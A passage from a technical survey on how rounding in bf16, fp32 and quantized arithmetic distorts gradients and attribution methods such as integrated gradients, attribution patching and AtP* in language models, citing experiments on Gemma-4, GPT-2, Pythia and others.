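The simplest gradient error caused by wrong hidden states occurs at a ReLU, the function max(0, *x*). Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If rounding turns an input of 10⁻⁷ into −10⁻⁷, the network's output barely changes, but the gradient through that unit becomes 0.

Jochymek, Vašinková and Gajdoš (2026), in *Efficient Poincaré Convolutions through Patch-Statistics Factorization*, found such a case while comparing faster versions of an image-processing layer with a reference version. The fp32 gradients typically agreed to about one part in a million. In one of ten tests on a small network, however, the exact input to one ReLU was only four fp32 units in the last place above zero, so its computed sign depended on rounding. The outputs still agreed to about two parts in a million, but several gradient tensors differed by up to 7.8%.

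An fp64 calculation then showed that the reference version had the wrong sign for this input. The version that failed the comparison had the correct sign, while another version that passed had the same error as the reference. In a second run, compiled from a different revision of the code, the two versions' results were reversed. Agreement between two fp32 programs is therefore weak evidence of correctness when a value lies this close to a boundary.

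Jochymek and colleagues also compared fp32 gradients in trained networks with fp64 gradients. The median relative error was about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for one architecture and 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁴ for another. These errors are small, but they are hundreds to thousands of times fp32's unit roundoff.

Lower precision makes boundary cases more common. At exactly zero, the slope of a ReLU is a matter of convention, and PyTorch uses 0. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, computed gradients with slopes of 0 and 1 to see how often the choice mattered. In exact arithmetic it almost never would. They drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small digit-recognition network and ran the whole dataset through each:

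| Format | Sets of weights with at least one affected batch | Share of all batches affected | Median change in an affected gradient, relative to its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 0.05% | 117 |
| fp32 | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 |
| fp64 | 0 | 0 | – |

Affected batches were very rare, but in those batches the choice changed the gradient by many times its norm. The networks were untrained, and the test counted only exact zeros, so it did not cover small inputs with the wrong sign. Such a rare event has little effect on an average over thousands of prompts, but it can completely change the attribution for one prompt.

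Most recent language models use smooth activation functions, whose slopes can't jump. Mixture-of-experts models still select experts discretely, so when rounding changes the selection, the gradient passes through a different expert. Even in a smooth model, slopes can change so quickly that an ordinary bf16 error alters the gradient much as a jump would.

### Gemma-4 on long prompts

Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, found this in Gemma-4, a family of open models from Google that accept text and images. Lee used LoRA to fine-tune the models to locate liver lesions in CT scans. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a pair of small trainable matrices, *A* and *B*, to each weight matrix. *B* starts at zero, so only *B* receives a nonzero gradient at the first step. Lee computed this gradient in bf16 and in fp32 from the same starting weights and measured the cosine similarity between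 the two, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

With CT images, the two gradients agreed well in the upper half of Gemma-4-12B, with median cosines of 0.98 or higher, but in the lowest third of the layers the medians were 0.01 and 0.02. The table gives the results for roughly the bottom sixth to quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | Prompts | Cosine between bf16 and fp32 gradients |
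|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | CT images, 2,400–3,600 tokens | median 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, about 2,260 tokens | −0.47 to 0.36, median −0.13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, about 730 tokens | median 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Text, 200–350 tokens | median about 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | CT images | −0.41 to 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Ordinary photographs | −0.04 to 0.15 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Text, 2,170 tokens | −0.41 to 0.40 |
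| Gemma-4-E4B | CT images | 0.08 to 0.96 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CT images | 0.67 to 0.93 |

Prompt length matters more than content. Padding a text prompt with unrelated text, or with one sentence repeated 140 times, did about as much damage as adding images. The effect is much weaker in Qwen3.8-27B, and Lee has no explanation for that.

Rounding in the backward arithmetic isn't the main cause. When Lee saved the hidden states from the bf16 run and repeated only the backward pass in fp32, the resulting gradient had a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 with the bf16 gradient. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for attention in their failing model. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.996 can still differ by 9%, so the backward arithmetic may matter when comparing similar scores, but it can't account for a cosine near zero. The hidden states differed by only 0.3 to 1.3% per token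 between bf16 and fp32, about the same as in the models Khatri measured.

### How much noise the gradient tolerates

A one percent error in the hidden states destroys the gradient, so fp32's much smaller errors might also be a problem. To test this, Lee ran Gemma-4-12B in fp32 and multiplied every entry of every layer's output by 1 + σε, where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Like rounding error, this noise scales with the size of each entry. Lee compared the noisy and noise-free gradients in the lowest 12 layers on five image prompts.

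| Noise level σ | Runs | Cosine with the noise-free gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 25 | at least 0.99 in every run |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | below 0.9 in two runs, lowest 0.23 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | above 0.9 in only three runs, lowest −0.38 |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | above 0.9 in one run, negative in five |

Fp32 rounding errors are around 10⁻⁷, well within the range where the gradient is stable. Noise of 10⁻⁴ already spoils most of the gradients, and the bf16 hidden states differ from the fp32 ones by 30 to 130 times that much. The outcome also depends on the random numbers used to generate the noise. At 10⁻⁴, one prompt had a cosine of 0.38 with one set and 0.96 with another, so a single run can easily make an unstable gradient look stable.

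The case for fp32 as a reference is good but incomplete. Noise proportional to each entry imitates the final rounding of a number, but the rounding error of a long sum depends on the size of its terms, so an entry near zero can have a much larger relative error. In an earlier version of the test, Lee scaled the noise to the typical size of all the entries in a token's hidden state. Noise of 10⁻⁷ was then enough to reverse the gradient of one prompt almost exactly, with a cosine of −0.99. Lee rejects this version as a model of fp32 rounding because it disturbs small entries far too much. The actual effect of fp32 rounding on small entries is probably between those of the two versions. Changing the fp32 attention code, which produces real differences in rounding, kept the cosine at 0.99 or more on five image prompts. Computing the gradient in fp64 for a few of these prompts would be a stronger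 check.

### Three layers and one image patch

Lee next compared the gradients with respect to the hidden states at each layer's output. On image prompts, the bf16 and fp32 gradients agreed from the top of the model down to layer 21, with a median cosine similarity of 0.96. The median fell to 0.6 at layer 19 and 0.2 at layer 17.

To find out which hidden states were responsible, Lee started from the same fp32 gradient at layer 21 each time and passed it down to layer 11, using bf16 hidden states in some layers and fp32 hidden states in the rest. The result stayed close to the all-fp32 result when only layers 12–14 or only layers 15–18 used bf16 states (median cosines of 0.99 and 0.93), but the cosine fell to 0.07 when only layers 19–21 did. Between layer 21 and layer 11, the gradient grew to between 11 and 206 times its original length.

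The feedforward networks in these layers compute

$$\text{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\,\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\,\right]$$

where φ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor with φ is a gate that controls how much of the other factor passes through. Lee blocked the gradient at different points of this formula, only at the positions of image tokens in layers 19–21, and left the forward pass unchanged. With bf16 states in every layer, blocking the whole output raised the cosine to 0.94 and reduced the growth of the gradient to about a factor of seven. Blocking only the gate raised the cosine to 0.86, while blocking only the factor with *W*_up raised it to 0.27. Most of the sensitivity therefore lies in the slope of the gate.

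A few image patches can dominate the unstable gradient. On the prompt with the largest gradient, one image token accounted for 54% of the squared length of the gradient reaching layer 11, and ten tokens accounted for 91%. The dominant token was a dark, low-contrast patch near the edge of the scan, far from the lesion. On two other prompts, the leading token was a completely uniform patch with more than a hundred identical copies in the same image. Blocking the feedforward path reduced the largest share from any single token on the first prompt to 8%, and that token was a text token.

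Despite these large gradients, the feedforward outputs at image tokens contribute little to the model's answers. Setting them to zero raised the loss from 0.653 to 0.697, while doing so at text tokens in the same layers raised it to 1.33. A map of gradient sizes would therefore highlight a nearly blank patch because of a path that has little effect on the answer. Lee measured the 54% share in fp32, so this would happen even without reduced precision.

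### How far the gradient predicts the loss

A gradient can be numerically accurate and still describe the model only over a tiny distance. Lee tested this by moving the trainable matrices in the lowest 12 layers a short distance against the gradient, then comparing the actual fall in the loss with the predicted fall. A ratio of 1 between the two means the prediction was perfect. Lee evaluated the loss in fp32 in every case.

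| Gradient | Distance | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| fp32 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 | 1.16 | 0.77 | −0.36 | 0.18 |
| bf16 | 10⁻⁵ | −0.05 | 0.34 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| bf16 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

The bf16 gradient predicted almost nothing on four of the five prompts. The fp32 gradient did better at the shorter distance, but at 10⁻⁴ its predictions had already failed on three prompts. Lee also tried 10⁻⁶, where the changes in the loss were too small to measure reliably in fp32. Islam and colleagues had the same difficulty when they divided small output changes by very small input changes.

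Higher precision can therefore give the correct slope without making attribution patching accurate. When the change in activation is large, the linearization error in these layers could be large even in fp64.

### From fine-tuning gradients to attributions

Lee measured gradients for fine-tuning and computed no attribution scores. The connection is the gradient with respect to the hidden states, which both calculations use. If a LoRA matrix *B* receives the input *Ax*_t at token *t* and adds to an output *y*_t, its gradient is proportional to

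$$\sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}\,(A x_t)^{\top}$$

where *L* is the loss. The inputs *x*_t come from the forward pass and differ by only about one percent between formats, so a cosine near zero must come mainly from the gradients ∂*L*/∂*y*_t. Lee's comparison at each layer's output is more direct evidence, because it doesn't involve LoRA at all and found the same collapse. Gradient times input and attribution patching multiply that same vector by an activation or by a difference between activations.

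Changing the metric from a loss to a logit difference changes only the vector at the start of the backward pass, not the layers' derivatives. The new vector could put less weight on the unstable path, so the size of the effect may vary between metrics on the same prompt.

The evidence is narrow. The noise test and the layer swaps used five image prompts on one model, and the comparison with other models used 4-bit weights. On long text prompts, the bf16 and fp32 gradients usually diverged gradually, and on two of five prompts they already disagreed noticeably at layer 21. The text prompts also tolerated noise of 10⁻⁴ better, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.99. Layers 19–21 therefore can't fully explain the disagreement on text, and Lee didn't identify its cause.

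Many interpretability experiments use short prompts, such as the "Mary" and "John" sentences, which are far shorter than anything Lee tested. The trend with length suggests that gradients are more reliable on these prompts, but three of 25 short text prompts on Gemma-4-12B had cosines below 0.1 in the lowest layers.

Averaging over prompts didn't make the gradient reliable either. When Lee scaled the gradients of ten image prompts to length 1 and summed them, the bf16 and fp32 totals had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. The prompts' gradients were almost perpendicular to each other, so the total grew no faster than its error. Averaging would help more for an attribution score that has the same sign on most prompts, but only if the errors are positive as often as negative.

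### What the stop-gradient repair changes

Blocking the gradient through the feedforward outputs of layers 19–21 at image tokens also works as a repair. The forward pass stays the same, and the backward pass treats those outputs as constants. In Lee's tests, the repaired fp32 gradients with and without noise of 10⁻⁴ had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. The median cosine similarity between the bf16 and fp32 gradients in the lowest 12 layers rose from −0.02 to 0.43, so the repaired gradient is still far from reliable in bf16.

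Over four fine-tuning runs with different random starting values, the repair lowered the average validation loss from 0.336 to 0.296. On this one task, removing the unstable path helped more than adding precision. A single run entirely in fp32, without the repair, reached 0.332, while the repaired bf16 run from the same starting values reached 0.298.

An attribution is supposed to describe the existing model, so it needs a more faithful gradient than training, which only has to improve the model. The repaired gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.35 with the ordinary fp32 gradient. It treats the blocked outputs as fixed, so it leaves out any influence on the metric that passes through them. This can be reasonable, especially when zeroing those outputs has little effect on the answer, but the result isn't the derivative of the original model. Scores that should add up to the full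 change in the output, such as those from integrated gradients, would generally no longer do so. Researchers who use the repair for attributions should report which outputs it holds fixed, and patch a few of the highest-scoring components to check whether their measured effects match the scores.

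## Integrated gradients and attribution patching

Integrated gradients scores should add up to the change in the network's output, a property called completeness, so researchers can check the scores by summing them. Attribution patching has no such check, so researchers usually test it against activation patching, which also has rounding errors.

### Completeness in low precision

When a program replaces the integral with an average over *m* points on the line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*, the completeness gap is

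$$\text{gap} = \sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) - \left[F(x) - F(x')\right]$$

In exact arithmetic, a gap means the program used too few points. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the gap and adding points if it is too large. In low precision, the gap can also have several other causes.

Neighbouring points on the line can round to the same number. Suppose one entry is 1.00 in the baseline and 1.05 in the input. Numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart in bf16, so this entry can take only seven values, even if the run uses 50 points. Other entries jump at different places, so the network's input follows a staircase instead of a straight line, and extra steps can't measure the gradient between one stair and the next. A baseline of zero causes less trouble because bf16 numbers are denser near zero. But the upper half of the line still contains only 128 bf16 numbers per entry, so some of the 150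 points that a 300-step run puts there must round to the same value.

The running total of the gradients can also stall. If a program adds ones in bf16, the total stops at 256. The next bf16 number is 258, and 257 lies halfway, so the usual rule for ties rounds it back to 256. If the slope is 1 at each of 300 points, the average should be 1, but the program gets 256/300, or 0.85. With 1,000 points it gets 0.26, so using more points makes the result worse. An fp16 total of ones stalls at 2,048 and an fp32 total at about 16.8 million. Dividing each gradient by *m* before adding doesn't prevent this, because the gaps between representable numbers shrink along with the total.

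Finally, the output may be rounded. The bf16 numbers just below 1 are 0.0039 apart, so every probability above about 0.998 becomes 1. If the probability of an answer rises from 0.9985 at the baseline to 0.9999 at the input, correct scores add up to 0.0014, but the rounded outputs differ by zero, so the correct scores fail the check. Wrong scores can also pass it. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the program computes it from a *p* that has rounded to 1. Every score is then zero, which matches the difference between the rounded outputs. A logit difference is a safer metric because it doesn't saturate in this way.

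### Too few steps or too few digits

Doubling the number of steps is the quickest way to tell these causes apart. If the function is smooth and each point sits in the middle of its segment, doubling *m* cuts the error from too few steps to about a quarter. A gap that levels off points to rounding, and one that grows suggests a stalled total. Changing one format at a time then narrows it down:

| Change | Too few steps | Stalled total | Rounded outputs | Rounding inside the model |
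|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the steps | gap shrinks | stays or grows | no change | levels off |
| Keep the running total in fp32 | no change | shrinks | no change | no change |
| Compute the final projection and metric in fp32 | no change | no change | shrinks | may shrink a little |
| Run the whole model in fp32, including the points on the line | no change | no change | shrinks | shrinks |

A small gap is weak evidence that the individual scores are right. If *ḡ* is the average gradient, the scores add up to (*x* − *x′*) · *ḡ*. An error in *ḡ* at right angles to *x* − *x′* changes the individual scores but not their sum. For example, two tokens with true scores of 0.6 and 0.4 could get scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which still add up to 1. An input with thousands of entries allows many such errors. Lee's results for Gemma-4 show that bf16 gradients in the lower layers can point in almost unrelated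 directions.

### From a path to a single gradient

Integrated gradients also works on internal activations. If a patch changes an activation *a* by δ, then

$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) = \int_0^1 \delta^{\top} \nabla m(a + t\delta)\, dt$$

The left side is the activation patching score, so integrating the gradient along the patch recovers the exact patching effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats this method as the upper limit on accuracy. It takes a lot of compute because the program has to move one component at a time. With ten points, the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B need 10,240 backward passes per prompt. A faster variant moves all the components together and needs only ten passes, but its scores mix each component's own effect with its interactions with the others.

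Attribution patching uses only the gradient *g* at the start of the path. Suppose the computed gradient has an error *e*_g, the computed activation difference has an error *e*_δ, and the final multiplication and addition contribute an error *e*_Σ. Ignoring the product of the first two errors, the estimate differs from the true patching effect by

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{attr}} - \Delta_{\text{patch}} \approx \underbrace{e_g^{\top}\delta}_{\text{gradient}} + \underbrace{g^{\top}e_\delta}_{\text{activation difference}} + \underbrace{e_\Sigma}_{\text{final sum}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta}_{\text{linearization}}$$

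where *H* holds the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the patched activation. The linearization error also has smaller terms of third order and above.

The activation difference is a subtraction of two rounded numbers. If one entry of a head's output changes from 0.701 to 0.704, bf16 stores the values as 0.6992 and 0.7031, and the computed difference is 0.0039 instead of 0.003.

The final sum is also prone to cancellation. The usual code multiplies the gradient and the difference entry by entry and adds up the products. Products of 3.01 and −2.99 should add up to 0.02, but in bf16 they round to 3.0156 and −2.9844, which add up to 0.031 even if the addition is exact. Converting the gradients and activations to fp32 before any subtraction or multiplication removes nearly all of this error and adds little overhead, but it doesn't remove errors already present in the gradient or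 the stored activations.

Nanda points out that because the estimate is linear, the scores of the heads in one layer add up to the score of the layer's whole attention output. This can serve as a test, because the two would be equal in exact arithmetic and any difference between them comes from rounding. Like completeness, the test compares only totals, so it can miss errors that both calculations share.

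### When a correct estimate looks wrong

The floor of an activation patching measurement doesn't shrink when the patch does.

Multiply the patch by a strength *t* between 0 and 1. The estimate becomes *At*, where *A* is its size at full strength, and the linearization error becomes *Lt*², where *L* = ½|δᵀ*H*δ|. If the patching error is independent of these with standard deviation σ, and the gradient is accurate, the typical disagreement between the two methods, relative to the estimate, is

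$$\frac{\sqrt{L^2t^4 + \sigma^2}}{At} = \frac{1}{A}\sqrt{L^2t^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{t^2}}$$

The first term under the root falls as the patch shrinks and the second rises. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

$$t^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{L}}, \qquad \text{where the relative disagreement is } \frac{\sqrt{2\sigma L}}{A}$$

For patches stronger than *t*\*, the disagreement mostly measures the linearization error. For weaker ones it mostly measures the rounding in activation patching.

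Suppose attribution patching estimates an effect of 0.50 at full strength and curvature adds 0.10, so the true effect is 0.60. With logits near 20, rounding the final logits gives a typical patching error of 0.072 in bf16, 0.009 in fp16 and 0.000001 in fp32. The table shows each error as a share of the estimate:

| Patch strength | Estimate | Linearization error | Patching error, bf16 | Patching error, fp16 | Patching error, fp32 |
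|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 20% | 14% | 2% | 0.0002% |
| 1/4 | 0.125 | 5% | 58% | 7% | 0.0008% |
| 1/16 | 0.031 | 1.3% | 230% | 29% | 0.003% |
| 1/64 | 0.008 | 0.3% | 920% | 115% | 0.013% |

At a strength of 1/16, the attribution patching estimate is within about 1% of the true effect. But if only one logit changes, a bf16 patching run returns either 0 or 0.125, so a researcher would conclude that the estimate showed an effect that didn't exist or was three quarters too small. The crossover is at a strength of 0.85 in bf16, 0.3 in fp16 and 0.003 in fp32. Even at the best strength, the two methods typically disagree by 24% in bf16, compared with 0.09% in fp32.

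Researchers rarely scale their patches, but the same problem arises because most heads have small effects on any given prompt. A median relative error over all heads in a bf16 model may therefore reflect the patching floor more than the gradient.

Scaling the patch by *t* can also reveal an error in the gradient. As *t* shrinks, the disagreement from linearization falls in proportion to *t*², the disagreement from a gradient error falls in proportion to *t*, and the patching floor stays constant. On a log-log plot, these have slopes of 2, 1 and 0. If the slope changes from 2 to 1 as the patch gets weaker, the gradient is probably wrong.

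### How large the linearization error is

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They also tested a second-order correction, which adds the curvature term ½δᵀ*H*δ to the estimate. The program never builds the full matrix *H*. It computes the gradient, takes its product with δ, and differentiates the result again, for about three times the cost of attribution patching. The table gives median relative errors over many components and prompts:

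| Component | Models | Attribution patching | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neuron, after the activation function | Pythia-410M and 2.8B | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Neuron, before the activation function | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and 2.8B | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Whole feedforward output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 16% |
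| Residual stream | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M | 42–45% | 14% |

The pattern fits Nanda's observation that the approximation works for small pieces but fails for whole hidden states. The linearization error for a typical attention head is only a few percent, so bf16 rounding error could easily exceed it.

The heads with the largest effects do worse. For these, Zhang and Wang averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and divided by the range of true effects:

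| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Corrections at five points | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18% | 12% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 20% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 69% | 66% | 64% | 64% |

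Such an error can change a head's rank. The twelfth head in GPT-2's fifth layer, which helps detect repeated names, has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. In the third row of the table, the patches are so large that a single correction overshoots, and dividing the path into shorter steps brings the error back down.

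The results on the factual prompts are harder to explain. On Pythia-410M, two methods that follow the whole path agree with each other but differ from the measured effects by 64%. With enough points, integrated gradients should match activation patching exactly. Zhang and Wang kept gradients in fp32 and used mixed precision elsewhere, so rounding in the patched runs may be the cause. But rounding distorts small effects most, and the correction reduced the median error over all of Pythia's heads to 1.1%, so abrupt changes between the sampled points, or some difference in how the two calculations apply the patch, seem likelier. Rerunning these heads in fp32 with several hundred points would help identify the cause.

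Zhang and Wang trace most of the linearization error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. When they predicted a neuron's error from the curvature of its own activation function, they were off by more than 750%. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. They therefore flag unreliable estimates by dividing the whole-network curvature term by the estimate. For the mis-ranked GPT-2 head, the curvature term is 1.32 times as large as the estimate.

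Normalization is a plausible source of error because it divides by the length of the hidden state. Kramár and colleagues analyze a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. When the clean vector (1, 0) is replaced with (0, 1), which has the same length, the true output is (0, 1), but the linear estimate is (1, 1). Treating the divisor as a constant, which Nanda had recommended for large patches, gives the right answer. If the patch instead changes (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the linear estimate is exact and the constant divisor causes an error of 0.1.

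In real models, normalization seems to matter less than this suggests. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the divisors with constants, one layer at a time. This eliminated the error in direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a head contributes directly to a logit. In GPT-2 small, that error had averaged 49% of the true effect. But the change did not significantly improve the accuracy of attribution patching. Fine-tuning also changes the model in other ways, but the result fits Zhang and Wang's view that normalization is nearly linear in its usual operating range.

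### Saturation and cancellation in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components, and their method, AtP*, adds a fix for each. Both situations involve quantities that are sensitive to rounding.

Attribution patching can greatly underestimate a patch's effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the score of one is higher by 7, which gives that token a weight of 0.9991. If patching its key removes the lead, the weight falls to 0.5. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0009, so the linear estimate of the fall is 0.006, about 80 times too small. A second-order correction raises the estimate only to 0.029. In bf16 the weight rounds to 1, and a slope computed from the rounded weight is exactly zero. AtP* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the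 rest of the model, which captures the large fall even in bf16. But when a patch barely changes the attention weights, AtP* subtracts two nearly equal rounded numbers, so those weights should be in fp32.

The other situation arises when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. A small relative error in either effect can then ruin the estimate. For one Pythia-12B neuron whose effect attribution patching had badly underestimated, the direct effect was 12.2 times the size of the total effect. A 0.4% error in the direct effect, about one bf16 rounding, would change the total by 5%. AtP* disrupts the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

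Kramár and colleagues also average the absolute values of estimates over prompts so that positive and negative effects don't cancel, but in low precision this keeps rounding errors from cancelling too. If a component has no effect and its estimates have normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average settles near 0.8σ instead of zero. Adding prompts makes the average more stable but no closer to zero.

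### Correcting the estimates with exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) takes a different approach to the linearization error, which often has the same sign for many components on a single prompt. The method patches a small, representative sample of components, takes the median error of attribution patching on that sample, and shifts the estimates for all unmeasured components by that amount. It uses its remaining patching runs to measure the components with the largest estimates.

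They tested it on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. They used 256 patches per layer, 64 of them for the sample. Attribution patching alone had a total absolute error of 1.4% to 1.8% of the total absolute effect. The correction lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

Averaging over prompts also does not remove the linearization error. After Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of attention heads over 100 prompts, most of the remaining errors had the same sign. Corrections learned from other prompts reduced these average errors by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased them by 52% on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B. So if a disagreement with activation patching shrinks as the number of prompts grows, it is more likely to come from rounding noise than from linearization,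 although a biased rounding error would persist too.

These experiments used fp32 with TF32 turned off, and Zhang and colleagues then checked whether fp32 was precise enough for the patching reference. They kept the fp32 model and its hidden states but recomputed the final readout in fp64. The table gives the improvement over patching the largest estimates, for four of their nine combinations of model and task:

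| Model and task | fp32 reference | fp64 readout, same estimates | fp64 readout, correction refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, indirect objects | 17.4% | 10.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 26.2% | 23.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, subject–verb agreement | 10.9% | 4.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, factual recall | 17.5% | 8.2% | 14.2% |

The correction still helped in all nine cases, but some of the gains fell by half or more when the estimates were left unchanged. A likely reason is that all the patches on a prompt share the rounding error in the unpatched output. A method that learns one common shift will learn this error along with the linearization error, so the shift appears accurate when compared with an fp32 reference that contains the same error. Refitting the correction with fp64 readouts restored most of the gain, as expected if this explanation is right. The effects of single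 neurons are small enough for fp32 rounding of the output to matter. The check did not cover rounding inside the model, which stayed in fp32.

### Second-order corrections in low precision

Neither of the Zhang papers tests the second-order correction with 16-bit gradients. Judging by the error formula, the correction helps only if the curvature term is larger than the errors in the gradient and the activation difference. For the mis-ranked GPT-2 head, the correction added 0.23 to an estimate of 0.17, so moderate rounding errors would not hide it. But for a typical head, the whole linearization error is only 4% to 7% of the effect. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.98, which was good agreement by the standards of Lee's Gemma-4 gradients, two vectors of equal length differ by 20% of that length. Not all of that difference lies along the patch, but a correction of 5% could easily be smaller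 than the error in the gradient.

The second derivatives also depend on the hidden states, so computing them in fp32 from bf16 hidden states gives accurate curvature at slightly wrong values of those states. Adding the correction to the estimate in bf16 can also round it away. Numbers just above 0.5 are 0.0039 apart in bf16, so adding a correction of 0.0015 to an estimate of 0.5 still gives 0.5.

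A cheaper-looking alternative estimates the curvature from two gradients at nearby points:

$$\delta^{\top}H\delta \approx \frac{\delta^{\top}\left[\nabla m(a + \varepsilon\delta) - \nabla m(a)\right]}{\varepsilon}$$

Finite differences are a poor choice in low precision because they subtract two nearly equal gradients and divide by a small number. If each product of gradient and patch has an error of 0.002, dividing their difference by a step of ε = 0.01 can produce an error of 0.4. Zhang and Wang found that finite differences also failed on large patches in Pythia-410M, where curvature changes along the path. Dividing the path into more steps reduces the error from changing curvature, but closely spaced activations can round to the same value, as in integrated gradients.

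For attention heads, a sensible minimum is to run the forward and backward passes in fp32 before adding a curvature term. If that takes too much compute, patching the few heads that matter in fp32 is simpler and measures their effects directly. On one Qwen3-8B task, Zhang and colleagues found that a second-derivative calculation took about as long as 15 patches.

### Comparing both methods in both formats

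Running activation patching and attribution patching in both bf16 and fp32 would separate the linearization error from the rounding errors. All four runs should use the same stored weights, prompts, components and patch direction, so that only the method and the arithmetic change.

| Comparison | Errors it measures |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching in fp32 against activation patching in fp32 | Linearization, plus small fp32 errors |
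| Activation patching in bf16 against fp32 | Rounding in the outputs and in the patched activation |
| Attribution patching in bf16 against fp32 | Rounding in the gradient, the activation difference and the final sum |
| Attribution patching in bf16 against activation patching in bf16 | All of the above, except errors the two methods share |

The last comparison is the easiest to run on a large model but the hardest to interpret, because both methods use the same rounded activations. An error in the activation difference affects both scores almost equally, so it cancels when a researcher compares them. Suppose a head scores 0.100 with activation patching and 0.095 with attribution patching in fp32, but 0.125 and 0.120 in bf16. The bf16 scores differ by only about 4%, but both are about a quarter too high.

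None of the papers by Kramár and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, or Zhang and Wang reports all four runs. Zhang and colleagues made the fp32 comparison in their main experiments. Zhang and Wang used fp32 for gradients and lower precision elsewhere, so their setup falls between the two formats. Lee compared gradients in bf16 and fp32 but computed no patching scores, and Wu and Xu compared logits without patching anything. These results suggest plausible sizes for the separate errors, but they come from different models and prompts, so they can't show which error dominates for a particular head.

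Edge attribution patching needs the same comparison, which Zhang and Wang's edge-level tests don't provide. The method scores connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. Each score is the change in the upstream component's output multiplied by the gradient at the downstream component's input. An error in a component's activation difference therefore affects the score of every connection leaving it, and an error in its gradient affects every connection entering it. One inaccurate gradient can move a group of connections across the threshold for inclusion in a circuit.

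Layer-wise relevance propagation can suffer from a different kind of rounding error. The method passes a score backward through the network and divides it among the inputs to each unit in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 1.00 and −0.98, their sum is 0.02, so their shares are 50 and −49. In bf16, −0.98 rounds to −0.9805, and the shares become 51.2 and −50.2. These still add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the error. Practical versions add a small constant to the divisor to limit the size of the shares, but in bf16 the constant must be large enough that rounding doesn't remove it.

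## Attribution and circuit discovery in quantized models

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes in bf16 and about 35 in a 4-bit format, so researchers who study large models often work on a quantized copy. The effect of quantization on an attribution depends on whether the software quantizes only the weights or also the activations.

### Gradients through quantized weights and activations

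Weight-only quantization replaces each weight matrix *W* with a rounded version *W*_q before the model runs. A layer then computes *y* = *W*_q*x*, and its derivative with respect to *x* is *W*_q. The backward pass therefore needs no special treatment. Apart from ordinary 16-bit rounding errors, it gives the correct gradient of the quantized network, which differs slightly from the original.

That gradient can still be far from the original model's. Lee found that in the lower layers of Gemma-4, changing the hidden states by about one percent could make the gradient point in an almost unrelated direction, and 4-bit weights probably change the hidden states by more than that.

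Activation quantization puts the rounding inside the function itself. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, study models with 4-bit activations and write the quantizer as

$$Q(h)_j = s \cdot \text{clip}\left(\text{round}(h_j/s),\, -q_{\max},\, q_{\max}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\alpha \max_j |h_j|}{q_{\max}}$$

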